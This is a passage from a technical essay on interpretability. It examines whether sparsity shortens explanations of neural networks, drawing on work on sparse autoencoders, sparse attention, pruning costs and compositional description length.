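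How many frequencies a network uses depends on its design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight, while earlier work found that multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer used every available frequency. For addition modulo 113, that would be 56. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain how ordinary training arrives at waves of these frequencies from random starting weights.

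### Saying where the weights are

A sparse network has fewer weight values to list, but its description must also include which weights are nonzero. Specifying the positions of k nonzero weights out of N takes about k log₂(eN/k) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and e is about 2.718. In the table, the number of nonzero weights stays at one million as the network gets wider.

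| Possible positions | Share of weights that are nonzero | Bits to name the position of each nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 4.8 |
| 100 million | 1% | 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 11.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 14.7 |

The network in each row is sparser than the one in the row above, has the same L0, and needs a longer description. If each nonzero weight's value takes 8 bits, specifying the positions takes more bits than specifying the values once the share of nonzero weights falls to 1 percent.

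Pruning a network of fixed size still makes its specification much shorter. A billion dense weights at 8 bits each take 8 billion bits to specify. If pruning leaves a million of them, specifying their values and positions takes about 19 million bits. With 1,000 times fewer weights, the specification is about 400 times shorter.

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues give the information needed to name positions as roughly L0 × log N, which grows as a model gets wider. But when they widened their models at the same L0, the circuits got smaller. Both can be true because a person tracing a circuit needs only the addresses of its edges. Naming one position takes 30 bits among a billion and 32 bits among four billion. If widening a model by that much removes more than about 6 percent of a circuit's edges, the list of addresses gets shorter even though each address is longer.

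The formula also assumes that the nonzero weights follow no pattern. An arbitrary choice of 42 weights out of 126 takes about 112 bits to specify, but the rule "combine neighbours in pairs and repeat" is enough to specify the parity tree's nonzero weights. Pruning the smallest weights does not encourage such patterns.

### Wider and sparser dictionaries

The same cost applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations to another person. The sender names the active features and gives their strengths, and the receiver rebuilds the activations from a shared dictionary. If L0 features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

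L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but each active feature takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways to send GPT-2's activations for one token.

| Code | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
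| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

The last figure follows from their formula, but they print 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The sparsest code is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's, but by much less than they state. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, which captures only 93 percent of the variation in the activations.

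The table leaves out the dictionary's length. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this length hardly matters when there are enough activations to send, since the sender transmits the dictionary only once. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 features, but not for one with an entry for every possible text, because a person would have to learn a new entry for almost every message. Including the dictionary's length would therefore strengthen their case against extreme sparsity.

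One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits and compared autoencoders of different widths that reconstructed the images equally well. In the widest and sparsest autoencoders, features looked like whole digits from the data. In the narrowest, they looked like small fragments or points. The autoencoder with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features were strokes that several digits could share. The researchers judged this from samples of features and did not ask anyone to rate them, so the evidence linking short codes to readable features is only suggestive.

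A short explanation is also not enough, since a compressed file is short but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. The words "big", "blue" and "ball" meet it, because a big blue ball is all three. If each feature's meaning depended on which others were active, a reader of the 25,000-feature dictionary would have to check about 312 million pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

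A standard autoencoder satisfies the requirement in one sense, because it rebuilds the activations by adding up a fixed direction for each feature. But later layers of the model can still combine the features in ways that explanations of the individual features don't predict.

Minimising description length can also favour a different dictionary from minimising the number of active features. Suppose features A and B are each on 10 percent of the time. A dictionary can store A and B, or split them into three features that are never on together: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always lowers the average number of active features. The table gives description length as the total entropy of the on-off features, the measure Ayonrinde and colleagues use.

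| How often A and B are on together | Active features, two stored | Active features, three stored | Bits, two stored | Bits, three stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When A and B are independent, adding a third feature for "both" makes the dictionary sparser but the code slightly longer. The third feature is worth adding if A and B usually occur together, because "both" is then common enough to justify it.

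Feature absorption follows the same pattern. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, absorption made the features sparser. But without absorption, a code that records the specific feature only when the general one is on takes 0.99 bits, while the absorbed version takes 1.01. The difference is tiny, but a sparsity penalty still favors the version with the longer code.

### Does sparse attention point to a few words?

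An explanation can also be short because it refers to things that themselves need long explanations. In many text classifiers, an attention mechanism takes a weighted average of internal states, one for each word. Researchers often treat these weights as a guide to which words mattered, and some made them sparse so that fewer words would stand out. The usual softmax function gives every state some weight, while an alternative called sparsemax can give a state none. For scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, softmax produces weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and sparsemax produces 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

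In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the sparser weights identify the important words. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM that reads the text in both directions on each of three datasets. The models classified film reviews from IMDb and SST as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts from 20News by topic.

They estimated each word's importance from how sharply the model's output responds to small changes in the word's representation, and did the same for the internal states. They then checked whether attention ranked the words and states in the same order. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Each cell gives the score for softmax, then for sparsemax.

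| Data and model | Agreement with the importance of words | Agreement with the importance of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| IMDb, transformer | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| 20News, LSTM | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| 20News, transformer | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| SST, LSTM | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| SST, transformer | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

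Sparse attention was usually a better guide to the internal states and a worse guide to the words, although the LSTM on SST clearly showed the reverse pattern. When Meister and colleagues increased the sparsity step by step on IMDb, the attention's agreement with the words tended to fall. A second measure, based on deleting one word at a time, showed no consistent difference between softmax and sparsemax.

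The mismatch arises because each internal state mixes information from many words. If every state draws equally on all the words in a ten-word text, attention that puts all its weight on one state still depends on ten words. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where one word determines a state, to 1, where all words influence it equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention lowered them by at most 0.10.

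Meister and colleagues also trained models to use attention weights very different from the original ones. The IMDb LSTM's accuracy fell from 90 to 76 percent when they kept the rest of the model frozen, but a new model trained with equally different attention still reached 90 percent. The new model had presumably moved the information to other states, so a state's position is weak evidence of which word it represents. They concluded that nobody should assume sparse attention helps without concrete evidence, though they noted an earlier study in which sparsity had made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

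Later results are more favourable where there is less mixing. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) studied networks whose attention selects among patches of the input. With sparsemax, the attention selected the relevant patch over 10 percent more often, but penalising the entropy of the weights brought no improvement.

Draye and colleagues made attention sparse throughout a language model, which also limits how much the states can mix. When the task was to copy a letter from earlier in a string, accounting for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried most of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. This second result is less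 secure than the first because it relies on cross-layer transcoders, which can leave out real steps. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Barez and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it requires finetuning an already trained model.

### When simplifying shortens the explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a general condition. They divide the length of an explanation into three parts:

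length = wiring + components + interpretation

One way to measure the length of an explanation is to add the lengths of three parts: a description of how the network's components connect, a description of what each component computes, and an interpretation that relates those computations to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting a network in a simpler form that behaves the same way lengthens the explanation only if the interpretation grows by more than the first two parts shrink in total.

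Parity of eight inputs gives a rough example. Describing it as a single component takes a 256-bit table, with one bit for each possible input. Describing it as a tree of seven XORs takes a single 4-bit table for XOR, plus the wiring. The wiring specifies two sources for each XOR, chosen from the eight inputs and the six other XORs. Each source takes 4 bits to specify, so the wiring takes 56 bits. The tree therefore takes 60 bits instead of 256, which makes it the better form unless XOR is at least 196 bits harder to explain than parity.

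But "the number of ones is odd" may be shorter than either. Gauderis and colleagues prove only that their measure is an upper limit on the length of the best explanation, so it can rank two ways of dividing up a network even when there is a shorter explanation of the whole network.

The interpretation term is the hardest to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues show that simplifying a network is guaranteed to help if the measure of simplicity ranks networks in the same order as how hard people find them to understand. This condition assumes much of what a researcher would want to establish. They also rely on a result that deep networks can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining many small functions, each with a few inputs. This result suggests that a sparse form usually exists, but not that training or pruning will find it.

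Work on network weights faces the same difficulty. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components and aims to minimise the bits needed to describe the ones used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues, who also decompose weights, caution that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that there is no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

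A pruned or sparsely trained network has fewer connections to explain, but the reader may have to explain more units, or units whose exact strengths now matter. Among equally faithful explanations, the sparse network's is longer if this added work exceeds the work saved. Pruning saved a lot of work in González's small logic networks but little in Zhang's vision transformers, whose circuits had no fewer nodes.
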